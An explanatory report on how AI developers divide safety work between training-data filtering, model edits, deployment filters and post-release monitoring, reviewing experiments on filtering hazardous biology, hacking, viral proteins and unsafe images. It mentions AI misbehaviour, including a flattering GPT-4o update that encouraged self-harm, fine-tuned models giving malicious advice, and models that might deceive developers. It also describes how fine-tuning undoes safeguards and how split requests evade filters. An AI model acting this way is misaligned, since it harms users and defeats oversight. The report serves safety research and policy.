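# Dividing AI safety effort between training-data controls and monitoring after release

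## Where can a harmful output be prevented?

Generative AI models produce text, images or computer code on request. Some of their outputs are harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, a sexual picture of a real person, or encouragement to someone considering suicide. To prevent such outputs, a developer can remove material from the training data, change the model after training, put a filter between the model and its users, or monitor how people use the model and respond when something goes wrong. Each of these measures takes money and staff time and sometimes interferes with harmless use, so the developer has to decide how much to rely on each.

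Large developers usually work in several of these places at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice by its usual name, defence in depth. Developers put safeguards in sequence so that if one fails, another may still work. Each place in a model's life where a safeguard acts is a layer. Layers differ in who controls them and in how easy they are to revise later.

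### One request from start to finish

If a user asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between people, the chatbot's answer depends on decisions that began long before the conversation.

A developer starts by collecting trillions of words of text, much of it from the web. This text includes virology papers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, gives as an example of data that may make a model better at assisting harmful biology. Data filtering means removing chosen documents, images or words from this material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Deep Ignorance*. The first removed documents that matched a list of terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In the second, a small language model read the documents that the list had caught and restored the harmless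 ones. At this stage, only the developer or whoever supplies the data can act, and they can easily restore a document removed by mistake.

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pre-training, the long first round in which it works through the whole collection of training data, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filtering failure may become apparent only at the end of a long run, and fixing it may then mean training the model again from scratch. During the run, a safety team has few established options. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions attempts to gather selected capabilities into separate modules that a developer could withhold at release, but researchers have shown this only at small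 scale.

The finished model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer can keep adjusting. Further training on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. A model-level edit is a change to the weights meant to remove or suppress a capability or behaviour. Refusal training is a common example. Staff write requests like the one about the virus, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model to imitate the pairs. Unlearning, a more ambitious kind of edit, is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. A user who rewords the virus question may therefore still get an answer. The developer can redo an edit later without repeating all of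 pre-training, and so can anyone else able to fine-tune the model, including customers of some models that run only on the maker's servers.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, groups data filtering and post-training techniques together as model-level interventions. The grouping makes sense as a description of where the safeguards end up, since both change the model's weights. For deciding how to divide effort, though, it hides a large difference between the two in how hard mistakes are to fix.

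The next opportunity is at release, when the developer decides who gets access to what. After testing the model, the developer can still hold it back or open access gradually. The Frontier Model Forum describes a staged deployment that starts with a small group of outside users under strict monitoring agreements, then expands to verified customers, then researchers, then the public. The developer can reverse each of these steps as long as the model stays on its own servers.

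A deployment filter is a separate program that checks requests or outputs while the model is in use and can block them. In one of the simplest forms the Forum describes, a second language model is given the text and asked whether it is harmful, yes or no. Purpose-built classifiers can check an answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. The company that hosts the model can make the filter stricter or looser without changing the model, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own filter. Each check takes computing power and may delay the reply. A filter that checks one message at a time is also bad at catching a user who splits the virus question into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

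Monitoring may catch that user. It means reviewing use, accounts and incident reports after release to find harms and respond to them. A reviewer reading the logs may see what the pieces add up to and close the accounts. Reports also come from outside the company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. As Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI went back to the previous version. That fixed the model but did not undo any harm from conversations people had already had with it. Developers can use an incident report to improve every earlier layer by adding rules to the filter, examples for fine-tuning, or entries to the training-data blocklist, although the blocklist helps only the next model.

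### Knowledge, content and behaviour

The virus question is about dangerous knowledge that a person could use to do harm elsewhere, such as how to build a weapon or break into a computer network. Filtering the training data is a natural approach because a model can hardly explain what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering works better against complex harms like help with weapons than against simple ones like offensive text. However, a user can still supply the missing knowledge by pasting documents into the request or letting the model search for them. Some dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Material on pathogens, for example, helps a model assist with vaccines, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when the skill is so closely intertwined with defence. Waiting for incident reports makes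 little sense as the main protection here, since one complete answer may be enough to enable harm and the developer can't see what the user does with it.

Some outputs are harmful in themselves, such as violent or sexual images and material that is illegal to possess. These are easier for an output filter to catch because it can examine the image without having to guess what the user will do next. Training data also matters because an image generator trained on pictures of naked people can be misused to make sexual fakes of real people, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A developer may therefore want to remove such pictures even though they are lawful. Developers have less choice about illegal material. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing law on child sexual abuse material can require technical controls on what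 goes into an AI system and what comes out.

Harmful behaviour is how a model acts towards a user or a computer system, such as when it encourages self-harm, deceives someone, or takes an action that nobody authorised. Often there is no document whose removal would have prevented it. Flattery like GPT-4o's can come from later training, because developers commonly fine-tune models towards answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like agreement. Bengio and colleagues report that models fine-tuned by researchers to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. Filtering looks weak against such behaviour. Casper and colleagues read the studies so far as showing that removing whole scientific domains can build durable safeguards, but that filtering aimed at propensities, such as toxicity or the readiness to refuse, does not.

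Developers can prevent harmful behaviour mostly through later training, filters and monitoring, and by limiting what the model can access. For example, a developer can cut an AI agent off from sensitive systems, or require a person's approval before it runs code. Monitoring matters more for behaviour than for weapons knowledge, because the same sentence may be fine in one conversation and dangerous in another, and a pattern may show only across many conversations. The three kinds overlap. An agent that breaks into a network without permission combines dangerous knowledge with harmful behaviour, and a developer could try to stop it by targeting either one.

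### Open-weight and closed models

So far this section has assumed that the developer keeps control of the model. That is normally true of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Their weights stay on machines controlled by the developer or a contracted host, and users send requests over the internet. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has files that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, but most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, small organisations adapt it to their own language or trade, and hospitals run it without sending patient records to anyone else.

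A person who downloads a model takes over control of it from the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these for a copy on someone else's computer. A deployment filter is a separate program, so the person running the model can leave it out. The developer has no account to close and no log to read. Refusal training is retained in the downloaded weights, but the user can fine-tune those weights. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw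 the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

Once a professional team has stripped a large open-weight model of its safeguards, it can publish the altered model for ordinary users to download and run as it is. Few people have the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, and Tse and colleagues agree that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Altered image models are already in use. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

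The distinction also matters more because open models can be nearly as capable as closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests from August 2025, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons.

When a maker publishes a model's weights, control of the later safeguards passes to other people. A well-meaning software firm that runs an open model can install a filter and keep logs, but it has to set up more itself because most closed models come with some filtering built in, as François and colleagues observe. Someone who wants a harmful answer can leave out the filter and logs. Hosting sites can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual users but does not stop a motivated one who finds a copy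 elsewhere. The maker may still have duties that depend on seeing how the model is used. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents.

The maker of an open-weight model must therefore do most of its safety work before release, by controlling the training data, making edits that might survive fine-tuning, and deciding when to publish. Tse and colleagues rate filtering out hazardous material as one of the most durable defences for such models. As an example of timing, they cite GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access through its servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

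There are not yet good figures on how all these layers compare in ordinary use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the limited evidence on real-world effectiveness as a key challenge for policymakers. Drug regulation is a useful comparison because it has figures of this kind. A new medicine must pass laboratory, animal and human studies (pre-approval testing) before a company may sell it. Once patients are taking it, regulators and companies keep looking for harms through reports, medical records and required studies (post-market surveillance), partly because some harms are too rare or too slow to show in a trial. Researchers can therefore count decades of outcomes, including which drugs left the market, which received a boxed warning (the most serious warning that the US drug regulator places on a label), and how long each took. AI has no comparable record of what early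 testing missed. The comparison is imperfect, partly because nobody can recall a downloaded model the way a pharmacy can send back its stock.

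## What does filtering the training data achieve, and how easily is it undone?

Data filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay in place after someone downloads an open-weight model. Its value depends on how much unwanted knowledge it keeps out of the model and how much effort it would take to put that knowledge back. Several large developers have mentioned filtering in their documentation, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained the same kind of model with and without the unwanted material and compared the two.

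### How the filter picks documents

O'Brien's team wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used the topics covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote the questions about related but less dangerous topics, such as viral genetics and laboratory techniques. The set comes with 24,453 scientific papers on those topics, which the team used as examples of what to remove.

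The team first built a list of keywords. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to search about 15,000 of the papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.

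Documents that the keyword list caught went to a classifier, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. It estimated how likely each document was to contain the target knowledge. The team set a very cautious threshold, removing a document if any part scored above roughly 1%. The strong filter, which removed 8.42% of pre-training documents, skipped the classifier and discarded everything that the keyword list caught.

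The full two-step process took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About two thirds of that went into having Llama models write and label examples for the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The computing needed to read the documents depends on how many there are, not on the size of the model being trained, so filtering should take a smaller share of the total for a larger model. The 0.83% figure leaves out staff time.

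On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those it was meant to catch (its recall), but only 44% to 58% of the documents it caught should have been caught (its precision), depending on the test set. The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "coronaviruses", so an ordinary news article about a vaccination campaign could easily contain two of its terms.

The waste was probably greater on the real training data. In one variant, the team set the classifier to remove only documents that it rated more likely than not to be hazardous. It removed 0.94% of the pre-training documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter discarded. If the classifier was right about the rest, the strong filter discarded about 30 million harmless documents out of 410 million in total, or roughly eight for every relevant one.

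The 98% figure also needs some caution because nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. The team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams, but hazardous knowledge in a forum thread may look quite different. The training data was also in English, and a keyword list would need much more work to cover the web's other languages.

### What the filtered models could no longer answer

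The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models are small by current standards, and the team stopped once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions.

A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore excluded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model with the strong filter scored 35.4%, which is clearly lower but still well above chance.

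In a harder version of the test, the researchers didn't show the model the four options together. They measured the probability it gave each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. The near-chance result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from this version only. The filtered models may have done better with the options listed because they retained some knowledge that the list helped them use, or because they were good at ruling out implausible answers. O'Brien's team leans towards the second explanation.

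Filtering did little damage to the model's other abilities. Across four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the strong filter lowered the average score from 56.1% to 55.5%. Most of the loss was on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, where the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%. The versions that used the classifier in at least one phase of training lost nothing on average. A developer who wants to preserve the model's knowledge of general biology can therefore spend a little more on the classifier, but the model will retain slightly more hazardous knowledge.

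Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering cut a model's performance on hazardous questions by 33%. That figure is relative to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy itself fell by only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, which reduced the model's margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

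Measuring from chance is reasonable, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right, and it makes the two studies easier to compare. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and all of it on the harder version. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored so close to chance that even a small drop is a large percentage of its above-chance score. Each of Anthropic's scores has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, which matters when the whole drop is 2.9 points. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that starts with a lot.

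Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on example documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate but too expensive to run over all the training data. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier did nearly as well, and the team used it for the main experiment. They then tried a two-step filter that used both, but models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained without any filtering. The team suspects that real training documents differ from the artificial ones Claude had classified so well. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy on test documents alone, and also has to train a model on the filtered data.

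O'Brien's team also tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

OpenAI has also had negative results with filtering. O'Brien said in 2025 that these results were hard to reconcile with the other two teams' positive findings, and called for more open research, particularly on whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

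### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If a travel guide contains one paragraph on treating malaria, the filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the entire guide. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology.

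During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights according to how wrong the prediction was. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of changing this process for medical tokens. In the first, the model could still read the tokens as context, but the program didn't adjust the weights based on the model's predictions of them. In the second, the program also replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never saw it. The placeholders make some sentences harder to follow but hide the medical knowledge more completely.

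Whether a token is medical depends on the words around it. "Virus", for example, may belong to virology or to computer security. To label tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing language model into features that people can describe, such as references to health. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier that needs less.

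Researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, because unfiltered models kept improving at medicine while filtered ones improved much more slowly. With the placeholder method, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

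The figure of 7,000 measures how far the model had fallen behind in predicting text, not the effort needed to reverse the filter. Other tests do suggest that the model lost usable knowledge. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

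When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But more aggressive filters made the models worse in all areas.

The largest model in this study is far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the trend could reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples a user supplies. A capable model might also work out a missing fact from the general science left in its training data. Small models are bad at such reasoning, so experiments on them cannot rule this out.

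### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who has the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien's team tried this by fine-tuning their own filtered models twice through the WMDP-Bio papers, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text). The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model afterward. Earlier safeguards that developers had added after pre-training usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, so a company that adapts such a model for its own purposes is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

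A filtered model that withstands ten thousand training steps is less protected than it may seem. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for very little extra money. The paper's four attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

Filtering's advantage over other safeguards may also be smaller than these results suggest. *Deep Ignorance* found filtering more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best later edits. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing an unlearning method, while reversing the placeholder method took 13 times as many. The two studies used different edits and different subjects, so neither ratio is conclusive, but a developer who filters whole documents should not count on a tenfold advantage.

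In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues directly measured what it takes to restore a capability that filtering removed. They studied models that read proteins instead of sentences and learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change what a protein does, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. For this reason, the makers of two other biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some on data without the viral ones.

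Filtering worked selectively, and its effect was stronger in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved as much as unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

The losses behind that average varied widely between viruses. Most of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, predictions about mutations in the influenza family barely got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, which may explain why filtering had the largest effect there. A safety team that relies on the average could miss a failure on the virus that worries them most.

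The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. After 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at filling in missing amino acids. At $4 an hour, that cost between $47 and $79. Restoring the model's ability to predict mutations cost about a third as much.

The cost of undoing the filtering rose with model size. It was around 15 dollars for a model about a fifth as large, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They found that larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their pre-training, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less.

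Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars, since one full run of that attack would cost about 50. The filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the attack, so complete recovery might cost somewhat more. The order of magnitude is probably right, though, which means the cost of computing gives a model of that size almost no protection.

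### The price of the missing data

All these prices are for an attacker who already has the data that the developer removed. That is a fair assumption for proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases. For weapons knowledge, finding and selecting the material may be the main expense. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP question sets and their accompanying document collections. O'Brien's team infers that a good fine-tuning collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers in those collections, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

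The removed data is itself sensitive, because a developer who runs a good filter ends up with a sorted collection of hazardous documents that an attacker would want for fine-tuning. Both O'Brien's team and Maiwald's kept theirs private. The protection from filtering also lasts only until one capable group publishes such a collection or a model fine-tuned on it, because everyone else can then skip the hard part.

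An attacker may not need the removed data to recover part of the ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predictions for viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so filtering still had an effect, though a smaller one than the first comparison suggested.

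More encouragingly, when the team removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the others. Data on other families was a poor substitute for the missing data. Restricting access to sequences from the few most dangerous viruses might therefore make the lost abilities harder to recover without hindering most research.

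### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments so far used small models unsuited to serious work. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied the idea to a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and the training program rewards success. Moonshot kept general coding skills. Anyone can now download the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

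On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without the cuts scored 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model gained about 48 points over the old one and would have gained about 57 without the cuts, so they prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

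Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, not to remove the skill altogether. By that standard, the drop of nine and a half points was useful. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The released version scored no higher than that, though it would have without the cuts.

So much of the ability likely survived for at least two reasons. First, the model is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and removing hacking material from the later rounds cannot erase what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large body of code, notice a mistake and test its idea has much of what it needs to exploit the mistake. Filtering out hacking material may therefore do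 little unless the developer also gives up some of the coding ability that makes the model worth using.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's size gives it some protection from fine-tuning. It has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so if the cost rose in proportion, the 50-dollar attack would cost around 20,000 dollars. This estimate is very rough, and the true figure could be much lower if the model uses only part of its weights for each token, as many large models do. The attack would also take more skill and equipment than fine-tuning a small model, but a criminal group or a government could afford it at either price.

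O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, has since become more pessimistic about filtering. In autumn 2026 O'Brien argued that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or paste it into a request. The 2025 experiments had already shown that filtered models could answer questions about a hazardous passage included in the request. Circuit breaking, an edit to the model itself, partly fixed this. At the time the team thought the weakness mattered little, since a person who could find the passage could read it without help. O'Brien now considers that a mistake, because today's AI agents can greatly help even a skilled person who already has the information, for example by planning and running experiments.

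O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve, and worries that companies will treat it as a complete solution. On this view, open-weight developers need a way to stop a model both from learning the dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. No one has a reliable method for that yet.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the developer could keep hazardous biology out of the weights and let vetted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the capable model by teaching the removed material to a copy of the filtered one, rather than training it from scratch. Filtering makes more sense in this setting because the developer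 can also control who fine-tunes the model and what users put into it.

### Why behaviour is harder to filter

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. After both teams gave their models ordinary safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team ran further attacks on the models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

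Maini's and Li's teams suggested that a model may need to see some harmful text to recognise it and learn to avoid it. O'Brien's team thinks this is true of behaviour but not of knowledge. A technical fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them is unlikely to produce the fact by accident. But insulting a user or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special information, and the words involved appear throughout the training data in innocent contexts. This explanation fits the results so far, though the team offers it as a hypothesis and has not tested it directly.

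Filtering out knowledge of a subject might make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about it, if models need to see harmful text to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everyday ones. The model trained with the placeholder method refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of everyday requests. It seems to have learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. The model trained with document filtering refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

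However, a model's unfamiliarity with a subject is a poor signal for distinguishing between parts of it. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one, which had learned the subject, at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not easily set different rules for different parts of the missing subject.

Some unwanted behaviour does depend on knowledge. An AI system trying to deceive its developers would be more effective if it knew how they monitor it. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe successful strategies for deception and sabotage, along with documents that encourage them. By the reasoning of O'Brien's team, this might make a model less skilled at deception but hardly less willing to deceive. A filter can also miss harmful documents. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*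 (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

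## Why do image models still make unsafe pictures after their data is cleaned?

Software can discard training pictures that show nudity or violence, and image models trained on the remaining pictures make fewer unsafe ones. But a model can still combine things it learned from harmless pictures into a harmful one, and removing everything it might combine this way would leave the model nearly useless.

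### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator first released in 2022, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public index of links to billions of web pictures with their captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the index for child sexual abuse material, partly by comparing the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION, the nonprofit that made the index, took it offline. It later republished the index without thousands of the links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*, but that could not change the models that developers had already trained.

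Until then, researchers had thought that image models produced child sexual abuse material only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photos of children (Fortune, 2023). A model can still do this after its developer has removed every illegal picture from its training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the more drastic remedy of removing all pictures of children. They used pictures of children wearing glasses as a legal stand-in for abuse images and measured how easily a model would draw them.

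*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. Filtering made the study's stand-in for child sexual abuse material only slightly harder to produce, and anyone able to fine-tune the model could remove that added difficulty. Filtering also changed harmless pictures, with the filtered models drawing noticeably older women when asked for a mother.

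A developer has to remove known abuse images even if doing so barely changes what the model can draw. Producing or distributing them is illegal in the US and most other jurisdictions, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes, and a developer who downloads them with the rest of a dataset ends up possessing them. Every further copy also wrongs the child in the picture. Researchers can't legally train a model on such images to measure their effect, so the benefit of removing them is unmeasured. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends checking every new dataset against existing lists of known material. A developer should budget for this check as a fixed cost, separate from spending on other safeguards.

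Developers face a harder decision about pictures that are legal to own but that they don't want the model to imitate, such as those showing nudity or graphic violence.

### How much difference unsafe pictures make

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out training pictures that a classifier had rated as highly sexual. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers still got explicit pictures from the model. It was hard to tell why, because nobody had trained the same image model on different amounts of unsafe data and compared the results.

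Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did that experiment in *No Safe Dose*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model several times, changing only the training pictures. The full collection had 7.94 million pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a classifier for nine kinds of unsafe content, flagged 96,000 (1.2%). The researchers removed every flagged picture to make the cleanest version. To make the two most contaminated versions, they added copies of flagged pictures until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the collection. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each trained model and checked them with LlavaGuard and three other classifiers.

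LlavaGuard classified 16.6% of the pictures from the model trained on the cleanest data as unsafe. The rate was 20.6% for the model trained on the original collection, 25.5% when 5% of the training data was unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% was. The team also trained the cleaned and original versions five times each from different random starting points. The average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%, so the gap of about four points is unlikely to be due to chance.

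The rate of unsafe outputs falls fastest when few unsafe pictures remain in the training data. Cutting their share of the data from 1.2% to zero lowers the rate by four points, but cutting it from 9.6% to 5% lowers the rate by less than one. A developer with a heavily contaminated collection therefore gains little from a filter that catches only half of the unsafe pictures.

The rates depend on how each classifier defines "unsafe", and none of the four uses a legal definition. For the model trained on the cleanest data, the rates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. With all four classifiers, the rate rose as the unsafe share of the training data increased from 0% to 1.2% and then to 5%.

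Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. The main burden was the computing needed for labelling. Running LlavaGuard over the collection took about 370 hours of GPU time, roughly three times as much as an average training run in the study. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering text took less than 1% as much computing as training. For images, as for text, filtering would take less computing relative to training if the model were larger.

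### The share of unsafe pictures or their number

Friedrich's team tested whether the share or the number of unsafe training pictures matters. They first trained a model on a random million pictures from the original collection, which had the same 1.2% unsafe share. This model produced unsafe pictures 21.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the original model, a difference that could be chance. They then trained a model on a million pictures that included all 96,000 unsafe ones from the original collection. This kept the number the same but raised the share to 9.6%, and the model produced unsafe pictures 26.2% of the time.

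Every version trained for the same number of steps and processed about 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, so versions with a higher share of unsafe pictures also trained on more of them in total. To test whether the share or the total mattered, the team trained another version, with 0.6% unsafe data, for twice as long. Between the halfway point and the end of training, the total doubled, but the model's rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share instead raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

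The longer training was run only once, but the results suggest that a developer who collects more data doesn't need a stricter filter, as long as the filter removes the same fraction. This did not hold for a collection of only 100,000 pictures, where the rate rose to 23.5%, perhaps because the pictures had too little variety.

### Harmless and adversarial requests

The team tested the models with 9,000 adversarial prompts, meant to draw out one of the nine kinds of unsafe content, and 1,000 harmless ones. On the harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's pictures were unsafe, which is within the classifier's error. The cleanest model produced 12 unsafe pictures in 1,000 and the most contaminated one produced 5. The whole effect came from the adversarial prompts, where the unsafe rate was 18.3% for the cleanest model, 22.8% for the original and 29.2% for the most contaminated.

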